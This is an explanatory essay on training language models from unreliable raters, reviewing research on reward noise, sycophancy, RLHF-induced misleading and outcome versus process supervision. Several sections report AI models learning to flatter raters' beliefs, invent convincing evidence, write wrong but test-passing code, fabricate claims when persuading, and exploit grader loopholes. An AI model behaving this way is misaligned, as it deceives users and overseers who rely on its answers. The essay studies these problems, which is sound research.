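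If the earlier rater, who accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, rates a model that is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.46 and $\sigma$ is about 0.50. After the adjustment, a correct answer gets $(0.70-0.46)/0.50\approx0.48$ on average and a wrong one gets $(0.30-0.46)/0.50=-0.32$. The difference is 0.80, which is $J/\sigma$.

If $p$ is the chance that the model answers a question wrongly and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a setting for how far each step moves the model, then in the simplest version of the analysis $p$ changes at the rate

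$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive whenever the model is sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If $J$ is zero, training has no tendency in either direction. If $J$ is negative, further training makes wrong answers more common until no correct ones remain.

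The formula also shows why models learn slowly from hard problems. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is largest when the model is right half the time, and about 28 times smaller when it is right 5% of the time. A model that never produces a correct answer can't learn even from a perfect rater, because the rater has no correct answer to reward.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a rater whose $J$ is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect rater. Their formula gives exactly twice as many when the rater accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the formula gives about three times as many steps, so the estimate is too optimistic for hard problems.

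### A test with deliberately wrong verdicts

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped some of the verdicts at random to imitate raters with different error rates. They trained the model for 1,410 steps, repeated each condition five times, and measured how many of 594 new problems it solved on the first attempt. Before training, it had solved 12.8%.

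| $J$ | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed at zero and lost almost all its ability at −0.1, a surprisingly large drop for such a small negative value. One possible reason is that a failing model writes longer programs, and the software gave programs over the length limit a reward of zero even if they were on the way to being correct. This would have lowered the real $J$ below −0.1.

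Two of the simulated raters had a $J$ of 0.3. The strict one rejected 70% of correct programs and the lenient one accepted 70% of wrong ones, yet the model learned slightly more from the strict one. The difference is 1.4 points, or about eight problems, so it may be chance. Rad and colleagues connect it to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict faster progress with the lenient rater, which never rejected correct work. Conditions at the start of training explain it better. At 12.8% accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 for the strict rater and 0.68 for the lenient one, because the strict rater accepts few programs, so each acceptance counts for more. These values assume very large groups. With the experiment's groups of eight, they are roughly 0.75 and 0.60. Rejecting correct work can therefore do less harm in training than accepting wrong work, even when both lower $J$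 equally.

*Rate or Fate?* claims that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive. The experiment was too short to test this, since the model's performance still differed between conditions when training stopped. The claim fails when developers penalize the model for moving too far from the original, as they often do. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so a weak rater leaves the model permanently worse than a good one would.

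The formula's most important assumption is that a rater's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on what it says or how it sounds. Even when the errors are random, results from real training don't always follow the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, completely random rewards, with a $J$ of 0, raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or the algorithm may have strengthened the model's existing habits. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so this uncertainty affects much of the evidence on faulty rewards, including Rad and colleagues' experiment.

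### How many ratings a weak signal needs

A small positive $J$ still points the right way on average, but it takes many ratings to separate it from luck. Suppose raters judge $n$ correct answers and $n$ wrong ones, with a correct acceptance rate of $a$ and a false acceptance rate of $f$. By the standard error formula used earlier for the exam problems, $J$ is $z$ times as large as its standard error when

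$$n=\frac{z^2\,[a(1-a)+f(1-f)]}{J^2}.$$

The numerator changes little between raters whose acceptance rates are not extreme, so the number of ratings grows roughly as $1/J^2$. Halving $J$ roughly quadruples that number.

In the exam-problem experiment, $J$ was 0.062 for people who saw bare answers and 0.210 for people who also saw the full traces. Bare answers would therefore need about $(0.210/0.062)^2\approx11$ times as many ratings. For a difference of two standard errors, the full formula gives about 510 ratings of each kind for bare answers and 40 with traces. The ratio is closer to 13 because the acceptance rates with traces also vary a little less.

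Both values of $J$ are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.07. If each were one standard error closer to the other, they would be about 0.13 and 0.14, and showing the traces would save hardly any ratings. If the true value for bare answers were zero, no number of ratings would be enough. The saving also might not carry over to AI judges, since Cai and colleagues found no clear change in average discrimination when their judges saw explanations.

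This calculation is consistent with Rad and colleagues' estimate that halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of training steps. Their formula assumes that each step averages over enough answers for luck to cancel out, and with a weaker rater, that takes more answers per step.

The ratings also have to be independent. If two AI judges make the same mistakes, the second adds little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. So a developer who pays for 11 times as many verdicts from similar judges may get much less than 11 times the information.

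### When errors follow the raters' beliefs

More ratings can't correct an error that most raters share. Raters who can't check an answer often fall back on what they already believe, so they tend to make the same errors, mostly on questions where the common belief is wrong.

Suppose that on 80% of tasks the raters' beliefs favour the right answer, and they accept 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On the other 20%, their beliefs favour a particular wrong answer, and the rates are reversed. $J$ is +0.4 on the first set of tasks and −0.4 on the second, and the average is

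$$0.8\times0.4+0.2\times(-0.4)=0.24.$$

Training on these ratings pushes the model towards the right answer on 80% of tasks and towards the wrong answer on the other 20%. If every task had a $J$ of 0.24, training would slowly push the model towards the right answer on all of them.

A larger panel would make this worse. If nine independent raters judge each answer and the majority decides, $J$ rises from 0.4 to about 0.8 on the first set and falls from −0.4 to about −0.8 on the second. The average doubles to 0.48, so the panel looks like an improvement, but it rewards wrong answers on the second set twice as strongly.

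The problem doesn't show in the model's score either. If the model is right half the time on every task at first, raters accept 50% of its answers in both sets. Once it learns to give the answer raters favour, they accept 70% in both sets, although the model is now always right on the first set and always wrong on the second. A model that was right on every task would score only 62% overall. Training on these verdicts therefore rewards a model that matches the raters' beliefs more than one that is always correct.

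Whether a real model learns to do this depends on whether it can predict which way the raters lean. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Nothing distinguished the reversed questions from the rest, so the model presumably applied what it learned from the majority to them too. Not every model tolerates this, since a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were reversed. Errors that come from raters' beliefs do follow a pattern, which a model could learn. For instance, it could learn that raters dislike surprising answers and avoid giving them.

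Another experiment in the review tested a predictable error. The program that marked arithmetic answers also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the marking was correct. When the loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Raters' beliefs fall somewhere between this loophole and random reversals, because they are predictable but favour the truth on most questions.

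Belief-driven errors can also change as the model improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. It caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a strong model's. A $J$ measured at the start of training, mostly on easy problems, could therefore be far too high for the model's later answers.

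### Telling the evaluator what she expects to hear

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on that supervisor's subjective judgment.

The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate and report an estimate, and the boss has a rougher one of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only reward the worker for coming close to her estimate. If he knows nothing about her estimate, his best strategy is to investigate carefully, because both estimates tend to lie near the truth. But if his measurement says 10 and he has heard that she expects 6, he earns more by reporting something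 closer to 6.

A rater who sees only an answer she can't check is in much the same position as the boss. The algorithm reinforces whatever she accepts, so the model can learn to please her without intending to. Hanson points out that in Prendergast's model the boss should hide her opinion until the last moment. Raters can't hide theirs for long during training, because thousands of verdicts gradually reveal what they believe.

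Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that an optimally designed contract can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Conformity is therefore not inevitable when an evaluator can't check the truth. But giving one point for each accepted answer is a much cruder scheme, and it has the weakness Prendergast described.

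Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a related result for language models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on human verdicts.) They considered users who state a false belief in their question. If the model agrees with the belief a fraction $s$ of the time, a small amount of training changes that fraction by approximately

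$$\beta\,s(1-s)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and the two averages are the rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting the user. Agreement increases whenever it earns more on average. With stronger training, the averages are no longer enough, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can decide the outcome.

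The factor $s(1-s)$ offers some protection to a model that rarely agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only 2% of the time, the same reward gap moves it about a thirteenth as far as a model that agrees half the time. The raters' preferences have the most influence on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. This works for beliefs that appear in the question, but it would be harder to apply to beliefs that a rater holds and never states.

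### Learning to persuade

Showing raters an argument creates the opposite danger, because training can then reward a model for arguing well rather than being right. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from models trained to predict human judgments. For the programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

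The researchers then had people judge the models' work from before and after training. People had three minutes for each story question, with the story and the model's argument to read, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The false acceptance rates below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
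|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a person tried, and they were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of human approval, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

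Later work weakened the case considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for story questions were never given the story. The model being trained was given only a short opening section, which lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward couldn't separate true arguments from plausible ones.

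Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, the full stories and general human preferences as the source of reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they took most of the story away again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two kinds of training, so they didn't show that the people in the original experiment judged any better than reported.

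*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend the restricted view as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either. If so, the experiment illustrates fairly well what happens in training when $J$ is near zero. The rewards gave the model almost no reason to be right, but they still varied with how convincing an argument sounded, so training pushed the model toward convincing arguments instead. Rad and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the errors have no pattern.

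*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) provides more recent evidence from models rewarded only for changing another party's belief. On one set of tests with a stubborn listener, the number of invented claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps. The model used false information in about 73% of cases when it trained against a neutral listener and in nearly all cases when it trained against a stubborn one. Raters who judge correctness give a milder incentive because they also reward some answers for being true, but the difference is small when $J$ is near zero.

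A model that shows only its final answer has much less opportunity to persuade raters, which is the main argument for hiding its reasoning from them during training. But the model still has an incentive to match what raters believe.

### When feedback is worse than none

A rater's comments can also do harm without being used for training, if a model revises its answer in response to them. Kumar and colleagues, who all work for the company Hosho, tested this by having an AI judge comment on a model's answers. The model then revised its answers, and a program checked the results. They withheld the task or the source material from the judge rather than the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of hiding reasoning.

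The main test used instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required format. One judge saw only the response, and another also saw the instruction. In one comparison condition, the researchers simply told the model to revise its response. In another, they gave it an accurate list of the requirements it had failed. They repeated the experiment with school mathematics problems and with questions that came with source material.

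| After one revision | Instruction requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Accurate report of errors | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge's feedback was clearly worse than no feedback at helping the model follow the instructions. With this feedback, the model fixed 90 failed requirements and broke 331 it had already met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already satisfied. The other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds of this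 feedback.

A judge that sees no instruction at all is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the format and length requirements, much as if the developer had given those separately. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by eight percentage points.

The other two tasks don't support such a strong conclusion. On the questions with source material, the uninformed judge's feedback did about as much harm as a bare request to revise. On the mathematics problems, the bare request did far more harm than the judge's comments. With nothing new to consult, the model spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions. Letting the judge see the mathematics problem didn't help much, because most of its complaints were still wrong.

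Seeing the task or source mattered more for a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its feedback improved the results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 percentage points when it had this material, and lowered them by 4 to 9 points when it didn't.

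## Rating outcomes and rating steps

An accurate list of errors improved the model's answers more than any other kind of feedback Kumar and colleagues tried, presumably because it gave the model something specific to fix. If a 20-step solution ends in a wrong number, a verdict on the final answer doesn't show which steps were wrong and which were sound.

Rating each step (process supervision) provides detail that rating only the final answer (outcome supervision) does not, but only if raters can see the steps. Researchers have compared the two methods since 2022, nearly always on problems whose answers they already knew.

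### How each kind works

Both kinds of rating usually rely on a reward model, which is trained on labelled solutions to score new ones. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a reward model of each kind at OpenAI.

The training data for the outcome reward model came from a version of GPT-4, which wrote 100 solutions to each of thousands of competition problems from a collection called MATH. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer and labelled the whole solution correct or incorrect. The reward model read every step of the solutions, but the labels it learned to predict depended only on the final answer. Its prediction at the end of a new solution is that solution's score.

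People labelled the steps used to train the process reward model. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral one is correct and easy to check but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. In most of the work, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct, and it scores a new solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. A single step with a probability of 0.05 therefore brings the score below 0.05. Longer solutions also score lower when their steps are equally likely to be correct. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, while twenty give 0.67.

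Developers can use either score to pick the best of many solutions or as a reward in training.

### A right answer from two mistakes

The two kinds of label disagree when a solution reaches the right answer by a wrong route. Suppose a square garden measures 10 metres on each side. Posts stand 2 metres apart all the way round, with one at every corner, and each costs \$7. A model works out the total cost:

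1. Counting both corners, each side has 10 ÷ 2 = 5 posts.
2. No post belongs to two sides, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 posts.
3. At \$7 each, the posts cost 20 × 7 = \$140.

The answer is right, but the first two steps are wrong. Five gaps need six posts, so each side has six. Each corner post belongs to two sides, so the correct count is 4 × 6 − 4 = 20. The first mistake makes the count four too low and the second makes it four too high, so they cancel out.

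Under outcome supervision, this solution counts as correct, and training makes all three steps more likely. A rater who labels each step would mark the first one wrong. If the model reuses the method for a straight 10-metre fence, step 1 gives five posts instead of six, and no second mistake cancels the error.

Models sometimes reach a correct answer through a false step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he uses every two days, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

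### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision, using the GSM8K school math problems. Their most outcome-based model was given only five written solutions, as examples in its prompt. It generated its own solutions and learned from those whose final answer matched the reference answer. Other models learned to imitate solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process supervision because the model learns every step.

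They also trained a process reward model. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column below gives the share of correctly answered problems where the reasoning contained a mistake.

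| Training of the model | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
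| Human-written solutions, then rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar rates of wrong answers, but training on final answers produced far more faulty reasoning behind right answers. The paper's abstract reports a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. This doesn't isolate the effect of process supervision, because the 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model, and the system that reached 3.4% used a reward model trained on outcomes. A fairer comparison within the experiment is 12.4% against 3.5%.

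Even those figures are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters reported it, the rate is 2.1% for the model trained on final answers and 0.5% for the other model. If one report is enough, the rates are 22.8% and 6.5%. In both cases, the first rate is about three to four times the second.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not carry over from mathematics to other domains, where bad steps are more likely to lead to a good result. The finding also depends on the reward model being given the steps as well as the final answer.

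Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They had the model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did clearly worse, and only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model's 63.8% and the majority's 61.3%.

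The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a more controlled test. They used their large process reward model instead of human labellers to label one set of solutions, then trained several small reward models on those solutions. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large model, which checked every step, than when they came from a program that compared only final answers, because the program accepted solutions like the one about the garden.

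Step labels also record correct work that a rating of the final answer misses. In the human-labelled solutions, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions ended in a right answer, mostly because the researchers had deliberately selected convincing wrong ones.

In both experiments, the outcome labels came from reference answers, so neither tested raters who had to guess whether an answer was right. Uesato and colleagues also gave the people labelling steps a full reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. Picking out convincing wrong solutions also required an answer key. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using known answers and don't show how well people can label steps in a problem that nobody has solved.

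Rewarding only right answers can also make a model's steps harder to read. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) reports this effect in models trained on school problems, and shows that also rewarding solutions a smaller model could verify reduced it. A model trained only on outcomes has no incentive to prefer clear steps to obscure ones, so raters who later need to check those steps may find them harder to follow than before.

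### Can outcomes teach as much as steps?

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether they provide information that a large enough set of outcome labels doesn't. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that the advantage of step labels is limited under certain conditions.

Total scores can reveal the value of individual steps. Suppose every solution has two steps, the first either A or B and the second either C or D. A solution's score is the sum of the values of its steps. A followed by C scores 1, A followed by D scores 0.5, B followed by C scores 0.5, and B followed by D scores 0. Then A must be worth 0.5 more than B, and C must be worth 0.5 more than D, although nobody rated the steps individually.

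Jia and colleagues do this on a larger scale. From a set of candidate rules for scoring steps, they choose the one whose totals come closest to the observed outcomes, measured by squared error. They then use it to estimate how well a new model would do. If $V$ is the new model's true average score and $\hat V$ the estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat V-V|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

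Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of rated solutions and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate rules. $C$ measures how well the rated solutions cover what the new model does. If the new model takes some step in some situation ten times as often as the old model did, $C$ is at least 10.

To keep the error fixed, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $H^3C$. Cubic growth with the length of the solution is a large improvement on the exponential growth in ratings that many researchers had expected. But "no harder" still allows for a sizeable factor, since doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound on $n$ by eight even if $C$ stays the same.

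The result holds only if the learning algorithm sees every step, even though the ratings cover only the outcome. The data must also come from a fixed set of existing solutions, and one of the candidate rules must be the true one. Each outcome score must equal the true total for its solution.

Coverage is a serious problem for language models. The example worked because the same steps occurred in different combinations. But researchers usually define a language model's situation at any point to include everything it has written so far, so the same situation rarely occurs twice. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage condition then requires covering entire solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to write that whole solution. $C$ would be at least a million, and the bound would guarantee very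 little.

The condition on outcome scores matters more when raters can't verify answers. If their mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, and $J$ is positive, fitting their labels still gives the same ranking of steps, but the differences between steps are multiplied by $J$ and so become smaller.

Mistakes that follow the raters' beliefs are worse, because the fitted rule then measures which steps lead to conclusions that raters accept. It gives low values to sound steps that lead to a surprising truth and high values to unsound steps that lead to the expected answer. The theorem therefore suggests that a developer with an answer key may not need step labels, but not that ratings of bare answers can replace those labels when there is no key.

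Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) limit the theorem further in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They studied models that generate new attempts as they learn, with outcome ratings that are right on average. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable coverage conditions. They also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward if the model learns from outcomes, but only quadratically if it gets feedback on each step.

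Length can also hide the effect of early steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats an AI's reasoning like a production line on which only the finished product is inspected. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the outcome's evidence about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with each step that follows. In one example, a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers, and each stage preserves 85% of the signal. The tests can identify faults about 47 stages back, too few for a 50-stage process. By the same calculation, testing ten times as many wafers would extend the reach by only about 14 stages, while one intermediate inspection would bring every stage within range.

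Emadi says this setting falls outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues' theorem, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length. The two results are therefore compatible. Which one is the better guide depends on how much the later steps of a solution obscure the earlier ones.

### Step scores from known answers

Several methods score steps without anyone labelling them. In Math-Shepherd (2023), a model continues a partial solution many times from each step, and the step's score depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer.

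The garden problem shows a weakness of this approach. After the false claim that each side has five posts, many continuations would multiply by four and get 20, so the step would score well. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms, that a correct answer can follow from an incorrect step.

Their own method trains a model to judge solutions. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or not, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards the model only if this prediction is right. Nobody checks the step labels, but reasoning that finds a real mistake is more likely to lead to the right prediction, so training reinforces it.

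The researchers tested the method on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there isn't one. The score is an average of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, and it is low if either accuracy is low.

| Judge | Source of its training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before this training | None | 60.3 |
| Same model after training by Fan and colleagues | 3,200 solutions with known outcomes | 85.2 |
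| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Step labels from Lightman and colleagues | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | None for this task | 79.3 |
| o1-mini | None for this task | 87.9 |

The table shows that a small model can learn to find wrong steps from a few thousand known outcomes. It doesn't show that outcome labels are better than human step labels, because the judges are different models and the two Qwen2.5 judges give scores without first reasoning in writing.

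Fan and colleagues also identify when this method should fail. The model doesn't need to check steps if it can guess the outcome without doing so, and its step labels improve little if it never becomes good at predicting outcomes. The method also weakens when the validity of the steps doesn't determine the outcome. In mathematics it nearly always does, but an AI agent that searches the web or uses software can take sensible steps and still fail. In a test with such agents, the same training raised the share of first errors that the model identified from 43.7% to only 49.1%.

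In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) instead divide the final reward among the steps. They train a model to predict from all the steps together whether the answer is right, then use a method from game theory to estimate how much each step contributed to the prediction. A decisive step should get most of the credit and a harmless restatement almost none. However, a step can contribute to the prediction without being correct. In the garden solution, the credit for the right answer has to be divided among three steps, two of which are false. The method scored about 60 on ProcessBench.

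All these methods start from known outcomes. So does a common shortcut, in which a strong model labels the steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), for instance, that model is given the correct final answer before it labels the steps. If raters' guesses replaced the known outcomes, the methods would turn those guesses into step scores. The scores would look like process supervision but would contain no more information about the truth than the guesses and whatever the scoring model could check itself.

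Some newer methods get step labels from a separate check. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof assistant Lean to train a judge that reads proofs written in ordinary language. These labels don't depend on a known final answer, so they can cover proofs that have no short answer to compare.

### The case for rating steps

The best-known argument for process supervision concerns tasks without known outcomes. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust a result because of how someone reached it. Engineers had no earlier launches of similar telescopes to rely on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists can't observe when someone made a stone tool, but they can check the reasoning that dates the layer of sediment around it.

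Outcomes are easy to collect for some AI tasks, such as keeping people watching videos, but hard or impossible to collect for others, such as forecasting decades ahead, making government policy or researching AI safety. According to the essay, AI may improve much faster at the first kind of task if developers train only on outcomes. The essay proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, an AI might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't and summarise the rest. A rater can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work.

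Stuhlmüller and Byun's second argument is that training on outcomes is less safe, because it rewards a model for whatever produces a good rating, including interfering with the measurement. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters judge each action when the assistant proposes it, a later change in the users' preferences can't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

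Written proofs are the clearest case in mathematics where a rater has to read the reasoning, since the final line contains nothing to rate. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained to find gaps in proofs and grade their rigour. The researchers used its grades as rewards to train a model that writes proofs, and that model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each proof gets one overall grade rather than a label for every step, but grading it still requires reading the argument.

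### What it costs

Step labels take much more work than outcome labels when the answer to a problem is known, because a program can then label the outcomes of thousands of solutions in seconds. To collect step labels, Lightman and colleagues had to test their labellers with 30 practice problems and keep monitoring their accuracy. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. The difference in work largely disappears when there is no answer key. As Lightman and colleagues point out, deciding whether a solution is correct then means looking for its first mistake, which is the same work as labelling the steps.

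Small errors by raters also add up over a long solution. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, catches 70% of unsound ones, and accepts a solution only if she accepts every step. With 20 steps, she accepts 67% of sound solutions and 20% of those with one unsound step, for a $J$ of 0.46. With 100 steps, the rates are 13% and 4%, and $J$ is only 0.09. Her labels for individual steps are as reliable as before, so she should report those instead of combining them into one verdict.

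Sometimes raters can't follow the steps. Uesato and colleagues mention computer chip design, where an AI can improve a layout by measuring its area and power use. Rating the design decisions would take an expert, who might reject a good but unfamiliar one. A model trained on those ratings would then learn to design chips the way its raters do. Emadi adds that a step in a proof can look odd until later steps explain it, so a rater who judges it too early may mark a sound step as wrong.

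A model can also learn to write steps that earn rewards but don't help. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on school problems. One version was rewarded for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. Another was rewarded only for its final answer.

| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length, in steps |
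|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most right answers, but also long, repetitive solutions that often contradicted themselves. According to the abstract, this training made the steps more valid, but these results show the opposite. The validity figures cover only 45 problems, so the difference between 22% and 40% could be due to chance. Still, one would expect this pattern from rewarding steps separately, because each step can match the reference even when the whole solution makes no sense. Emadi makes a similar point with a 100-step argument in which each step has a 99% chance of being right. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Rewarding the share of right steps would give this argument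 a nearly perfect score on average, even though it usually fails.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model, which scores individual steps, is itself a trained model, so the model being scored may learn to exploit its mistakes too. Human raters can be exploited in the same way if they prefer steps that sound confident or familiar.

Finally, the written steps may not be how the model found its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a language model's reasoning happens inside the network and that the text needn't represent it. This doesn't matter for a proof, because a valid argument establishes its conclusion however the model came up with it. It matters much more when the steps are supposed to show why a model made a decision, because raters may then be rewarding a respectable justification for a choice the model made on other grounds.

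### Which kind works where

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process supervision otherwise. The choice also depends on whether raters can check the steps, so there are four cases.

| | Raters can check the steps | Raters can't check the steps |
|---|---|---|
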